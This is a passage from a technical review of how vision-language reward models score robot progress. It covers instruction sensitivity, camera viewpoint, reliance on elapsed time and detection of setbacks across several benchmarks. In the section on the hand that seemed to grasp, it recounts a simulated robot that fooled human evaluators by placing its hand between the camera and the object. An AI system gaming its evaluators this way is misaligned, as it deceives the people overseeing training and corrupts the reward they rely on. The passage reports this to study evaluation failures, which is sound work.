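| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.2% | 94.1% | 86.9% | 90.6% | 46.7% | 41.1% |
| Robometer | 54.3% | 84.8% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| ProcVLM-2B with a demonstration | 80.5% | 83.8% | 84.6% | 80.2% | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B Preview | 8.7% | 20.5% | 10.2% | 14.1% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

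GPT-6.1 Sol kept nearly all of its success accuracy in the new scene. In the standard scene, however, it scored the instruction with the correct object above the one with the wrong object only 61 percent of the time, and scored the two equally another 11 percent of the time. Robometer ranked the correct instruction higher 54 percent of the time, barely above chance, and in the new scene its result for all four changes matched random ranking.

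These errors are surprising because most of the simulated tasks replace the object with one that isn't part of the task, like the coasters. A model could reject the altered instruction just by detecting that there are no coasters. A reward model can therefore still work with a new tablecloth but fail to check which object the instruction names.

Robometer's score changes with the instruction, but often in the wrong direction. Every version of Robo-Dopamine gave exactly the same result for the original and altered instructions in more than half of the comparisons. Since the video and the demonstration stayed the same, this suggests that Robo-Dopamine's score depends mainly on how closely the robot follows the demonstration. It can still tell successes from failures as long as the demonstration shows the right task, which explains how it can have a success accuracy of 86 percent while almost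 ignoring the instruction.

Liu and colleagues trace some of these differences to training. Robometer's different-task pairs train it to separate whole tasks, which it does well. When the wrong instructions came from other tasks in the benchmark, it ranked the right instruction first for 82 percent of videos in the standard scene and 91 percent in the new one. But the training pairs rarely require it to distinguish bread from coasters when everything else is the same. Flora-Rewarder's training includes criteria for individual steps, which is consistent with its better results on small changes. RoboRMBench, a benchmark from September 2026, tests for a related weakness in language instead of vision, where the reward changes when the same instruction is reworded.

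## How much does the score depend on the camera?

Suppose a cup stands on a plate and two cameras both show it clearly, but a reward model scores the scene 0.9 from one camera and 0.6 from the other. This is a viewpoint error, because the task state is the same and both images contain the information needed to score it. If the second camera instead showed only the back of the robot's arm, with the cup somewhere behind it, that information would be missing and any score would be a guess.

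Evidence can be missing even when every object is in view. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyviewMeter* that a cube resting on another cube can look much like a cube standing behind it. If the two images are identical, a reward model that relies on one image must give both the same score p. The correct scores are 1 for the stacked cube and 0 for the other, so the errors are 1 − p and p. If both states are equally common, the average error is 0.5 whatever p is. Better training can reduce viewpoint error, but in this case the model needs a second view or some other clue about depth.

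### The hand that seemed to grasp

A robot can also bring about such an ambiguity itself. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies on human judgements instead of a written reward. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds and picks the better one. A network then learns a reward r̂ that predicts these choices, with

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / [exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)]

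where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. The policy learns from r̂ while people continue to compare new clips.

OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the method's best-known failure, which the paper doesn't mention. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluators into thinking it was grasping it. No pretrained model was involved, and people are good at recognising a grasp, but from that camera a hand in front of the object looked like a hand around it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

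The evaluators in the paper's own experiments had a "can't tell" button for cases such as a pendulum that had swung off the screen. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the evaluator notices that something is missing, so it doesn't help against a convincing illusion. Christiano and colleagues also left comparisons marked "can't tell" out of the training data, so the network never learned which images were impossible to judge and still produced a reward for them. Their instructions did cover one such case by telling evaluators to prefer a pendulum that was visibly upright to one they couldn't see, a kind of rule that encourages the robot to keep the evidence in view.

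A pretrained reward model could have a similar option. ProgressLM, for example, can return "unanswerable" instead of a progress value. But this ability is rare, and none of the 27 evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested signalled that the camera view needed to judge the outcome was missing.

### Wrist cameras and external cameras

Many robots carry a camera on the wrist, which moves with the gripper and shows the object up close. *ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) compared this view with those from two fixed cameras, one on each side of the robot, both far enough away to show the whole arm.

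Their method prompts a VLM to divide a task into subtasks. For "pick the cheese from the counter and place it in the cabinet", the VLM first tracks the grasp, then starts again with the placement. At each step it receives only three frames: the first frame of the current subtask, the previous frame and the new one. It describes the new frame and estimates progress on the subtask, and the method combines these estimates into a score for the whole task. The short context also counters VLMs' tendency to report steady progress whatever the video shows.

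The test set has 543 videos of 27 tasks in simulated kitchens. Some show near-expert behaviour, while others contain random movements that Schroeder and colleagues inserted into expert recordings. They computed true progress from distances in the simulator, such as those from the gripper to the object and from the object to its destination, so this measure doesn't depend on the camera.

*ROVER* and two simpler prompting methods all did best with the wrist camera. With the external cameras, their progress estimates followed the true values less closely and their frame descriptions contained more errors. *ROVER* was the best of the three from every camera, but its performance still depended on the view.

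Schroeder and colleagues think the decline probably occurred because something sometimes blocked the view of the object or gripper. If so, the problem was missing evidence, but the comparison can't confirm this. The cheese also looks much smaller from an external camera, and small objects made CLIP's errors more dependent on the background. Comparing frames in which the object was fully visible from all three cameras would help separate these explanations.

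*Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (2026) reports that a camera on the robot's head gave lower errors than cameras on its arms for most tasks, so the wrist isn't always the best place for a camera either. When the robot used a cabinet, the mean error was 5.90 percent with the head camera alone and 4.11 percent with all three cameras. A wrist camera gives a good view of a grasp, but it may not show whether the cabinet door is open.

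### One reward model and seventeen cameras

The camera tests of CLIP and ReWiND described earlier showed that the reward changed with the camera, but not which camera gave the better score. Tu and colleagues could measure which was better because their progress labels come from the simulator's state and are the same for every camera.

The researchers adapted Robometer separately to four ManiSkill tasks: picking up a cube, pushing a cube, stacking two cubes and inserting a peg from the side. Each task had 600 attempts: 360 successes, 120 failures and 120 that included a recovery from a mistake. The training cameras stood at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side. The tests used 17 cameras, including four at familiar angles, eight between 1 and 61 degrees outside the training range, and four with a narrower field of view.

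Their method, AnyviewMeter, gives the model information about the position of the camera. The image encoder divides each picture into an 8-by-8 grid of patches. For each patch, the method computes the line along which the camera sees it and describes that line, or ray, with six numbers. If c is the position of the camera and d the direction of the line, the numbers are the components of d and of

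m = c × d

where × is the cross product. The direction alone isn't enough, because two cameras at different heights can look in the same direction. With a horizontal direction d = (1, 0, 0), a camera one metre above the origin has m = (0, 1, 0), and one at two metres has m = (0, 2, 0). Together, d and m identify the line exactly.

The rays also contain information about which patches could show the same object. For two rays i and j, the quantity

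dᵢ·mⱼ + mᵢ·dⱼ

is zero only if the lines meet or are parallel. If it isn't zero, the two rays can't have hit the same point. The network starts with weights that make this quantity available when it compares patches, though training is free to change them.

AnyviewMeter can also process two cameras together. Robometer processes its frames as a sequence in which each part can use only earlier parts. If frames from cameras A and B alternate, B's picture can draw on A's picture from the same moment, but not the reverse. Tu and colleagues let the two pictures from each moment draw on each other, but not on pictures from later moments. A side view can then help settle whether the cube in the front view is on top of the other cube or behind it.

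The table gives the mean absolute error in progress, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each cell, the first number is for familiar angles and the second for the angles furthest outside the training range.

| Task | Original Robometer, one camera | Fine-tuned on images, one camera | AnyviewMeter, two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.202 → 0.194 | 0.107 → 0.099 | 0.033 → 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.242 → 0.262 | 0.074 → 0.163 | 0.033 → 0.043 |
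| Stack two cubes | 0.284 → 0.295 | 0.140 → 0.135 | 0.046 → 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.161 → 0.155 | 0.059 → 0.112 | 0.028 → 0.031 |

The original Robometer's error is large for every group of camera angles and hardly changes between groups. If true progress were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always gave 0.5 would have an error of 0.25, and Robometer does worse than that on cube stacking. Similar average errors can also hide large differences between individual cameras, so the steady error doesn't show that the scores are independent of the camera. In a smaller test on picking up a cube, Robometer's scores from the best of five cameras had a correlation of 0.788. Averaging them with the scores from the worst camera reduced the correlation to 0.434.

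Fine-tuning on images cuts the error by roughly half or more at familiar camera angles, but on two tasks it leaves the model less accurate at angles far from those used in training. For pushing a cube, the fine-tuned model's error is 0.074 at familiar angles and 0.163 at far ones. Fine-tuning is still worth doing, because the fine-tuned model is better than the original even at far angles. However, an engineer who tested it only with the training cameras could underestimate the error from a moved camera by more than half. Picking and stacking show no such gap.

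With two cameras and rays, the gap nearly disappears. But this comparison changes several things at once, and the second camera stays in the same position in every test, so half of the model's input comes from a familiar angle even when the first camera moves to an unfamiliar one. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from this extra information.

The fixed camera alone probably doesn't explain AnyviewMeter's low errors, though. Averaging the scores from two cameras can't give an error larger than the average of their separate errors. For pushing a cube, the image-tuned model's error was 0.163 from the far cameras and 0.111 after averaging with the fixed camera. Its error from the fixed camera alone must therefore have been at least 2 × 0.111 − 0.163 = 0.059, more than AnyviewMeter's 0.043. The same calculation gives minimum errors of 0.041 to 0.150 for the other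 three tasks, each higher than AnyviewMeter's error on the same task.

Results for picking up a cube from the far angles give an idea of what made the difference:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| One camera, images only | 0.099 |
| Two cameras, scores averaged | 0.101 |
| Two cameras, images processed together | 0.049 |
| Two cameras, with attention in both directions | 0.037 |
| Two cameras, with rays as well | 0.034 |

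Averaging didn't help, while processing the images together halved the error. Adding the rays reduced it only slightly more. The version in the third row had half as much training as the two below it, so the exact size of each improvement is uncertain. Weighting each camera by how much it could see wasn't reliable either. For the original Robometer on the peg task, this gave a correlation of 0.646, compared with 0.743 when all cameras counted equally. Giving more weight to the better view should have helped if missing evidence were the only problem.

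The rays matter more when there is only one camera. When the task was picking up a cube, they lowered the error by 27 percent at familiar angles, about 14 percent at far angles and 21 percent with the narrower field of view. So knowing where the camera is seems to help the model interpret pictures in general, but it doesn't specifically correct the model's errors from new positions.

Tu and colleagues also tested invariance directly by calculating the standard deviation of scores for the same state seen from different cameras. With one camera at a time, it was 0.041 to 0.057 without rays, depending on the group of cameras, and 0.034 to 0.048 with them. Both ranges are small compared with the full scale, but these models had been tuned to this one task, and a standard deviation of 0.05 could still be larger than the progress the robot makes in a single step.

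A real-robot test compared a fixed camera with a wrist camera for picking up a cup, stacking cups and putting a cup on the plate of the same colour. After fine-tuning on both views, the image-only model had almost the same mean error with the fixed camera (0.104) as with the wrist camera (0.107). The wrist camera's advantage in *ROVER* may therefore partly reflect which views an untuned VLM can interpret well. Averaging the two views gave an error of 0.103, while AnyviewMeter reached 0.081.

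The real-robot test used the same camera arrangement for training and testing, so it doesn't show the effect of moving the fixed camera. It also included no failed attempts. Each result in the study comes from a single training run. The held-out angles, except for the changed field of view, were also used to help choose which version of each model to keep, so they weren't entirely new to the method. The method needs calibrated cameras, whose positions and lenses the engineer has measured, but Tu and colleagues haven't yet tested how much a calibration error would matter. They also haven't tested whether a policy learns better from the improved scores.

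### Learning one reward from several views

*MVR* uses the cameras only to train a function f that scores the robot's physical state. After training, moving a camera can't change f's output for a given state, but f still learns from ViCLIP's scores, which depend on the camera.

During policy training, the method renders every ninth attempt as a video from one of four sides, chosen at random. ViCLIP gives each video o a similarity score ψ(o) with the instruction. For a pair of videos, the probability that o is better than o′ is

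P(o better than o′) = σ(ψ(o) − ψ(o′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function f learns to reproduce these probabilities from its average value over the states in each attempt.

Of two equally good runs, one filmed from the front might score 0.30 and one filmed from the side 0.25. This pair wrongly teaches f that the first run was better. But the camera is chosen at random, so other pairs have the opposite error. Since f doesn't receive the camera angle, it can't learn to favor runs filmed from the front, and over many pairs the camera's effect largely averages out, though it makes the training signal noisier. To reduce the noise, Luo and colleagues add a loss term that gives two runs similar internal representations if ViCLIP rates their videos as similar. Without this term, the results were less stable.

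The experiments used HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid where the maximum return is 1,000. The next table compares training with one fixed camera, with random views, and with the simulator's task reward alone. Every version with a camera also received the task reward.

| Task | Task reward only | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Random views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 577 | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 |
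| Run | 648 | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Slide | 515 | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
| Sit on a movable chair | 512 | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |

Any camera angle works for standing. For running, the camera at 180 degrees led to a return of 875, while the one at 270 degrees led to only 568, less than the robot achieved without any visual reward. The 180-degree camera was the worst choice for sitting down. Luo and colleagues explain that the distance between the robot and the chair is easier to see from the side, so the problem there seems to be missing evidence. The returns are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differ by hundreds of points, so the smaller differences in the table may be chance.

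Random views gave the best result on two tasks and the second best on running. This is useful because an engineer rarely knows the best camera in advance. Giving ViCLIP all four views at once worked less well, with returns of 673 for running and 511 for sitting. Luo and colleagues suggest that joining the videos breaks the continuity of the movement. Extra views may have helped AnyviewMeter but not ViCLIP because only AnyviewMeter was trained to combine synchronised views.

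*MVR* also includes a task in which the humanoid walks through densely packed poles, which often hide parts of its body from any one side. The return rose from 602 with the task reward alone to 956 with *MVR*. That is a large gain, but without a single-camera version for comparison it isn't clear how much of it came from using several views.

In these experiments, good camera coverage made the visual reward a better supplement to the task reward, but not a replacement for it. When the robot received only the visual reward, its return stayed below 10 on all four tasks in the table.

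Adding a wrist camera to *MVR* had mixed effects on ten Meta-World tasks. Success rose from 60 to 80 percent for pushing an object past a wall and for unplugging a peg, where contact between gripper and object matters most. It fell from 50 to 20 percent for pushing a block backwards, and the average over all ten tasks fell from 54 to 51 percent. With five training runs per task and large differences between runs, none of these changes is certain, but they fit the other results, in which the best camera depends on the task.

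## Do the scores follow the task or the passage of time?

Even with a perfect view, a model can give the right score for the wrong reason. In a video of a robot successfully putting a cup on a plate, the cup gets closer to the plate over time, so a model could score every frame correctly either by tracking the cup or by counting frames. The two methods give different scores only when something goes wrong, such as when the robot drops the cup or puts it on the wrong plate. Elapsed time is then a spurious cue. Purposeful movement is another, because a robot that is making progress is usually also moving.

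### How time becomes a cue

Robot datasets contain mostly successes, and the easiest way to label a frame of a successful video is by its position in time. Zhang and colleagues note that reward models trained on the order of frames often rely on the assumption that later states are closer to completion. Suppose a model always receives eight evenly spaced frames from a successful video, labeled 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. It can reach zero training error without using the images, by outputting 1/8 for the first frame, 2/8 for the second and so on.

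Some developers guard against this. ReWiND, for example, gives only the first frame a position code, so the network can't infer progress from the frame number, and trains on rewound videos. But Liang and colleagues point out that real setbacks happen forwards in time. A dropped cup falls and may roll away, whereas in a rewound video the gripper carries it back to where it started.

VLMs can have a similar bias before anyone uses them as reward models. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) tested seven video models with questions about reversed clips. For six of them, including five from the Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 families, 59 to 75 percent of the wrong answers would have been right for the original clip. Random errors would have produced about 37 percent. Robometer starts from a Qwen3-VL model. A reward model with this bias could well mistake a robot undoing its work for progress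 on the task.

### Shuffling the frames

In Generative Value Learning (GVL), the method mentioned earlier, Ma and colleagues shuffled a video's frames before asking Gemini 1.5 Pro for completion percentages. The prompt begins with the video's first frame, labeled 0 percent complete. Without this starting point, the direction of the video would often be ambiguous, since opening a drawer looks like closing it in reverse. The remaining frames follow in random order. The VLM describes each frame and gives its percentage, taking its earlier answers into account, which helps keep the scale consistent. When Ma and colleagues asked about each frame separately, the average VOC on one large robot dataset was −0.08, compared with 0.74 for GVL.

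When the frames were not shuffled, VOC was distributed similarly for successes and failures. It also stayed high when the instruction described a different task from the one in the video. With shuffling, VOC for failed attempts was spread over the whole range, and the correct instruction gave the highest VOC in 9 of 13 tasks. For many mismatched pairs, the VLM refused to give percentages because the frames and the instruction were unrelated. Ma and colleagues suspect that VLMs rely on chronology because their training videos show frames in order.

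When the frames are shuffled, VOC gives some indication of whether an attempt succeeded. Ma and colleagues tested this on simulated attempts, about half of them successful. Counting those with a VOC above 0.5 as successes was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for asking the VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded. They also used GVL's estimates to give more weight to the most productive steps in demonstrations for seven real-robot tasks. This improved four policies and worsened two, both of which had average VOCs below 0.2.

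Shuffling the frames prevents a VLM from relying on the order in which they arrive, but the VLM might still infer the original order from something irrelevant in the images, such as a moving shadow. The frames of a robot smoothly carrying a cup to the wrong plate are also as easy to sort as those of a success, so a high VOC can't rule out this kind of failure. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that VOC is unsuited to repetitive tasks such as wiping or stirring, where the frames have no unique order.

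### The probability of "True"

GVL worked poorly with open-source VLMs. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, attribute this to the models' difficulty in writing accurate numbers rather than to a poor understanding of video. Their method never asks for a number. It shows a VLM the video up to time t, followed by a statement that the robot in it completes the task, and measures the probability that the VLM's next word is "True":

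rₜ = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

Repeating this for longer and longer parts of the video gives a curve, which Chen and colleagues rescale so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1. On 497 successful robot videos, the method had a VOC of 0.942 with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.316 for GVL with the same VLM and 0.858 for Robometer. The method requires no training, and the LeRobot robotics library includes it with Qwen3-VL-8B as the default, according to Hugging Face's *TOPReward* documentation page.

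The rescaled curve can look convincing even if the VLM's probability that the task is complete stays near zero. Suppose the log-probabilities at three points in a successful attempt are −6, −4 and −2, so the probability of "True" rises from 0.2 to 13.5 percent. In a failed attempt they are −6.0, −5.9 and −5.8, so the probability stays below 0.4 percent. After rescaling, both curves have the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and both have a VOC of 1.

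Chen and colleagues caution that VOC doesn't test whether a score depends on the instruction, so they tested this separately. For 150 successful videos, the mean log-probability was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 19 and 0.6 percent. The score clearly depends on the instruction, but an instruction from another task often names objects that aren't in the video, so the VLM could reject it without judging the robot's progress. RoboValue's results on reversed videos also suggest that part of TOPReward-32B's high VOC comes from the passage of time.

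### A benchmark in which time and progress diverge

RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang and colleagues released in November 2026, consists of 1,117 videos of five types of robot attempting 52 tasks. The robots were running learned policies, so the failures arose naturally rather than through editing. Annotators listed the conditions in each instruction and marked when the robot met or lost each one. A program turned these events into a score over time, which fell at least once in more than half of the attempts.

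The main test samples one frame per second and checks whether a model's score moves in the same direction as this label. The label changes 17,381 times, and 1,702 of these changes, just under 10 percent, are setbacks.

A model that never reports a setback would be right 90 percent of the time, so Liang and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of real setbacks that the model detects, and precision is the share of its reported setbacks that are real:

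F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 10 setbacks and a model flags 20, of which 5 are real, its recall is 0.5, its precision is 0.25, and its F1 is 0.33. A model that never flags a setback has an F1 of 0. In RRM-Bench-1K, a model that flags every change as a setback has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.098, so its F1 is about 0.18, which is a useful baseline for the figures below.

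The 27 evaluators are 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs and Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. The table shows a selection. Its ranking column gives the τₐ score used earlier for Robometer, but here τₐ compares attempts by their final scores. The two general-purpose VLMs in the table scored whole videos.

| Model | VOC | Ranking | Setback precision | Setback recall | Setback F1 |
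|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.167 | 0.422 | 0.240 |
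| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| TOPReward-8B | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 |

The clock has a perfect VOC but detects no setbacks. RoboReward-4B has a fairly high VOC of 0.807 but detects only 4 percent of the setbacks. It has only five grades, and unlike the clock's score, its score stayed the same at 73 percent of the changes. A score that rarely moves still gets a high VOC if most of its moves are upwards. TOPReward detects half of the setbacks, but 89 percent of those it reports are false, so its F1 is barely above the baseline.

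VOC has some value for general-purpose VLMs: among the seven, those with a higher VOC also tended to have a higher F1 on setbacks, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Among 18 specialised models the correlation was only 0.38, so an engineer choosing between them would learn little from VOC about how they respond to setbacks.

Liang and colleagues also compared each score with elapsed time and with the task state, using 131 attempts in which the label didn't rise steadily or ended short of completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more closely with time than with the task state in most of these attempts. This happened in 75 percent of the attempts for Robometer and 39 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. The two correlations were usually close, with a median difference of no more than 0.05 for any evaluator, so most of the scores follow time only slightly more closely than the task state.

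The low recall figures depend partly on a labelling rule. Labelled progress rises while the robot attempts a step and falls back if the attempt fails, and these falls make up half of all setbacks. If a model gives no credit for an unfinished grasp, its score doesn't drop when the grasp fails, and this is counted as a miss. Misses are harder to excuse for the 704 setbacks that followed a drop or a failed release. The general-purpose VLMs detected only 12 to 39 percent of these when they scored whole videos.

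### What misled the models

RRM-Bench-1K also groups videos into four suites, each of which separates the task state from something that usually goes with it. One suite shows motions that have no effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In one of its videos, the robot moves as if to water a plant, but no water reaches the plant. Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' scores for this video, and the scores from six models, including Claude Opus 5.5, stayed level or rose after the failed watering.

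Across the whole benchmark, motion affected the three VLMs that did best at comparing pairs of frames. They reported progress 9 to 10 percentage points more often when the robot had completed an action that didn't advance the task than when it had completed no action. Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and another specialised model, SOLE-R1, showed no such difference, but only because they reported progress so often anyway, including at 51 to 72 percent of the setbacks.

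In the suite of broken constraints, the robot picks the wrong object or destination, leaves something out or ignores a required order, though it may grasp, move and release objects successfully. Step-by-step judgements were worst in this suite. The general-purpose VLMs reported a setback 10 to 36 percentage points more often than average after a drop, but at most 4 points more often after a placement at the wrong destination. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. Robometer reported a setback 19 points more often than its average after a wrong placement, but no specialised model detected more than half of these errors.

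Liang and colleagues also checked how often a failed attempt from these two suites ended with a score at least as high as that of the median completed attempt at the same task. Among 34 failed attempts, this happened in 3 percent for Flora-Rewarder, 6 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9 percent for Robometer, but in 56 percent for TOPReward and 72 percent for VLAC-8B. Some models therefore detect most of these failures at the end, even though they miss many of the errors along the way.

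Another suite covers achievements that the robot later loses. In one video, the robot puts a book back and then knocks over the whole shelf. Five of the nine plotted models lowered their scores to 0.05 or less, but VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1, a model that reasons in text before scoring, gave higher scores at the end than before the accident. Most models detected lost achievements better than other setbacks. Robometer detected 55 percent of them, although it labels only about 15 percent of all changes as setbacks. Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B Preview detected 68 percent, and RoboReward detected none. These figures are based on 66 setbacks from only seven attempts.

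In the last suite, the decisive part of the scene is hidden from the camera, and each video is usually paired with a clear view of the same attempt. Liang and colleagues found that Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and setbacks, fell for 24 of 26 evaluators when the view got worse, but by no more than 0.13. In 22 of the videos, nothing relevant to the task was visible. Six of the seven general-purpose VLMs still reported progress in 55 to 99 percent of cases when they compared pairs of frames from these videos.

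One would expect this from a model that relies on time or motion. But the prompt allowed only two answers, closer to the goal or further from it, and "closer" is a sensible guess because nine in ten changes are increases. When the same VLMs scored whole videos and could give the same score more than once, their scores hardly changed.

Some missed setbacks are also due to a poor view rather than a preference for rising scores. On a subset of the videos, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on setbacks rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it compared pairs of frames from three cameras at once.

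### Ranking finished attempts

The same models did much better when they only had to compare finished attempts. For each of 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues checked whether the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 85 percent of the time, and Flora-Rewarder and Jev 1.14 were each right 75 percent of the time. A random choice would have been right 44 percent of the time.

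Final scores also worked well for filtering training data. Only 47 percent of all attempts were fully complete, but when Liang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring tenth, the share rose to 100 percent for Robometer, 93 percent for RoboReward and 87 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. This filter compares attempts at different tasks, so a model could do well partly by giving higher scores to easier tasks. A model couldn't benefit from this in the 28-task test, which compares only attempts at the same task.

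RoboReward's 93 percent is compatible with its F1 of 0.072 because filtering attempts only requires judging how they ended. If a robot drops a cup and never picks it up again, the last frame shows evidence of it. The developers also trained RoboReward to grade whole attempts. An engineer can use such a model to discard bad recordings, even though its scores would be a poor guide from one second to the next.

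In Liang and colleagues' test, TOPReward picked the most complete attempt only 38 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Chen and colleagues reported that it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.939, but they used a different score. Theirs combined the growth in the probability of "True" relative to "False" with a direct yes-or-no question about the whole video, while Liang and colleagues used the rescaled probability of "True". If each attempt is rescaled separately, as in Chen and colleagues' progress curves, any attempt that ends at its own highest point gets a final score of 1, whether it succeeded or not. The two results may therefore reflect the scoring formula more than the VLM's ability to recognise success.

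### Two frames or the whole video

The form of the query also affects which setbacks a VLM detects. For a pair query, Liang and colleagues sent two frames taken one second apart and asked whether the second was closer to the goal. For a sequence query, they sent all the frames in order, asked for a completion percentage for each, and used the difference between neighbouring percentages to determine the direction of progress.

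| VLM | Pair: precision | Pair: recall | Sequence: precision | Sequence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.736 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.264 | 0.331 | 0.697 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.287 | 0.384 | 0.688 | 0.196 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.123 | 0.466 | 0.442 | 0.176 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.145 | 0.464 | 0.322 | 0.075 |

For every 100 real setbacks, GPT-6.1 Sol detected about 36 with pair queries and raised about 73 false alarms. With sequence queries, it detected 24 and raised about 9 false alarms. All seven VLMs detected fewer setbacks but raised fewer false alarms with sequence queries than with pair queries.

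Part of the difference comes from the answer format. In a pair query, the VLM has to choose between progress and a setback even if the two frames look almost identical, which produces false alarms. In a sequence query, it can repeat the previous percentage. The VLMs did so at 16 to 61 percent of the changes, and each repeat counted as a miss. The queries also differ in how much context they provide. Two frames can show a cup slipping from the gripper but not whether the robot had already put another cup in place. A whole video shows both, but a VLM that has to assign percentages to dozens of frames may not lower them for a brief setback.

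Zhang and colleagues also warn that errors accumulate when an engineer adds up pair comparisons to get total progress. If a robot takes ten equal steps forward and the model scores two of them as steps back, the total is 8 − 2 = 6 instead of 10. Sequence queries avoid this problem, but in RRM-Bench-1K they include frames from after the moment being scored. A robot that needs its reward immediately would not have those frames.

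RRM-Bench-1K also tests GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same model it used for the other two kinds of query. The F1 on setbacks was 0.240 with GVL's shuffled frames, 0.305 with ordered sequences and 0.329 with pairs. Shuffling had been essential for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but here it gave the lowest score of the three. Gemini 3.8 Flash may depend less on frame order than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but the prompts also differ. The sequence prompt tells the VLM not to force its scores upwards and not to treat elapsed time or motion as evidence of completion.

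Prompt formatting can also affect the scores. When Chen and colleagues wrapped the prompt in the standard chat-message format, TOPReward's average VOC with Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.945 to 0.500 on three groups of robot videos.

### Larger models from the same series

One might expect larger models to rely less on time. RRM-Bench-1K includes four specialised series with a smaller and a larger version:

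| Series | VOC, smaller → larger | Setback F1, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC, 2B and 8B | 0.370 → 0.414 | 0.171 → 0.169 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3B and 8B | 0.324 → 0.389 | 0.202 → 0.211 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 Preview, 4B and 8B | 0.598 → 0.605 | 0.242 → 0.226 |
| RynnValue, 4B and 8B | 0.459 → 0.522 | 0.235 → 0.236 |

The larger version has a higher VOC in every series, but its F1 on setbacks is about the same or slightly lower. Liang and colleagues attribute the remaining weaknesses to what the models learn from, how they represent the task and how engineers query them, none of which changes with size alone. If the training labels give later frames higher scores, a larger network can learn that pattern more precisely, but it should be no more likely than a small one to lower its score when the robot puts the cup on the wrong plate.

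The comparison covers only models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that model capability is irrelevant. Among the general-purpose VLMs, Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 of 0.354 on sequence queries and the lighter Claude Haiku 5.5 had 0.122, though they may differ in training as well as size. Chen and colleagues tested TOPReward, which involves no reward training, at two sizes. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters lowered its VOC from 0.942 to 0.864 on their own benchmark but raised its AUROC for detecting success from 0.939 to 0.965. Choosing between the two by VOC would therefore favour the 8-billion-parameter version, which was worse at detecting success.

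### Mistakes that the robot corrects

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) also argues against time-based labels, on the grounds that they equate elapsed time with progress and that reversed videos don't reproduce the dynamics of real mistakes. Its dataset, ReSTEP, has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Every recording ends in success, so every mistake is followed by a recovery.

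Wang and colleagues use these marks to train a progress estimator called REMORA. Its target rises evenly within each stage but falls during an error. If the target was rising by α per frame and had reached v when an error of L frames began, it falls by

β = min(α, v/L)

per frame. Afterwards it climbs again, at whatever rate is needed to reach the end of the stage on schedule. With α = 0.002 and v = 0.5, an error of 90 frames lowers the target by 0.18, and an error of 15 frames lowers it by 0.03. The size of the fall thus depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much it undoes. At 30 frames per second, a three-second empty grasp that changes nothing costs six times as much as a half-second drop that ruins the robot's work. These labels teach a model that progress can fall, but the clock still determines by how much.

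REMORA's estimates were more accurate and ordered the frames better than those of SARM, an earlier model that also learns the stages of a particular task. For parcel handling, however, this result is weak evidence of how the model responds to mistakes. The parcel recordings have 461 error frames, compared with 584,348 frames that carry a stage label, so errors make up less than 0.1 percent and hardly affect the average. The bottle recordings are the better test because their share of error frames is about 3 percent.

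## Which failures look like successes to these models?

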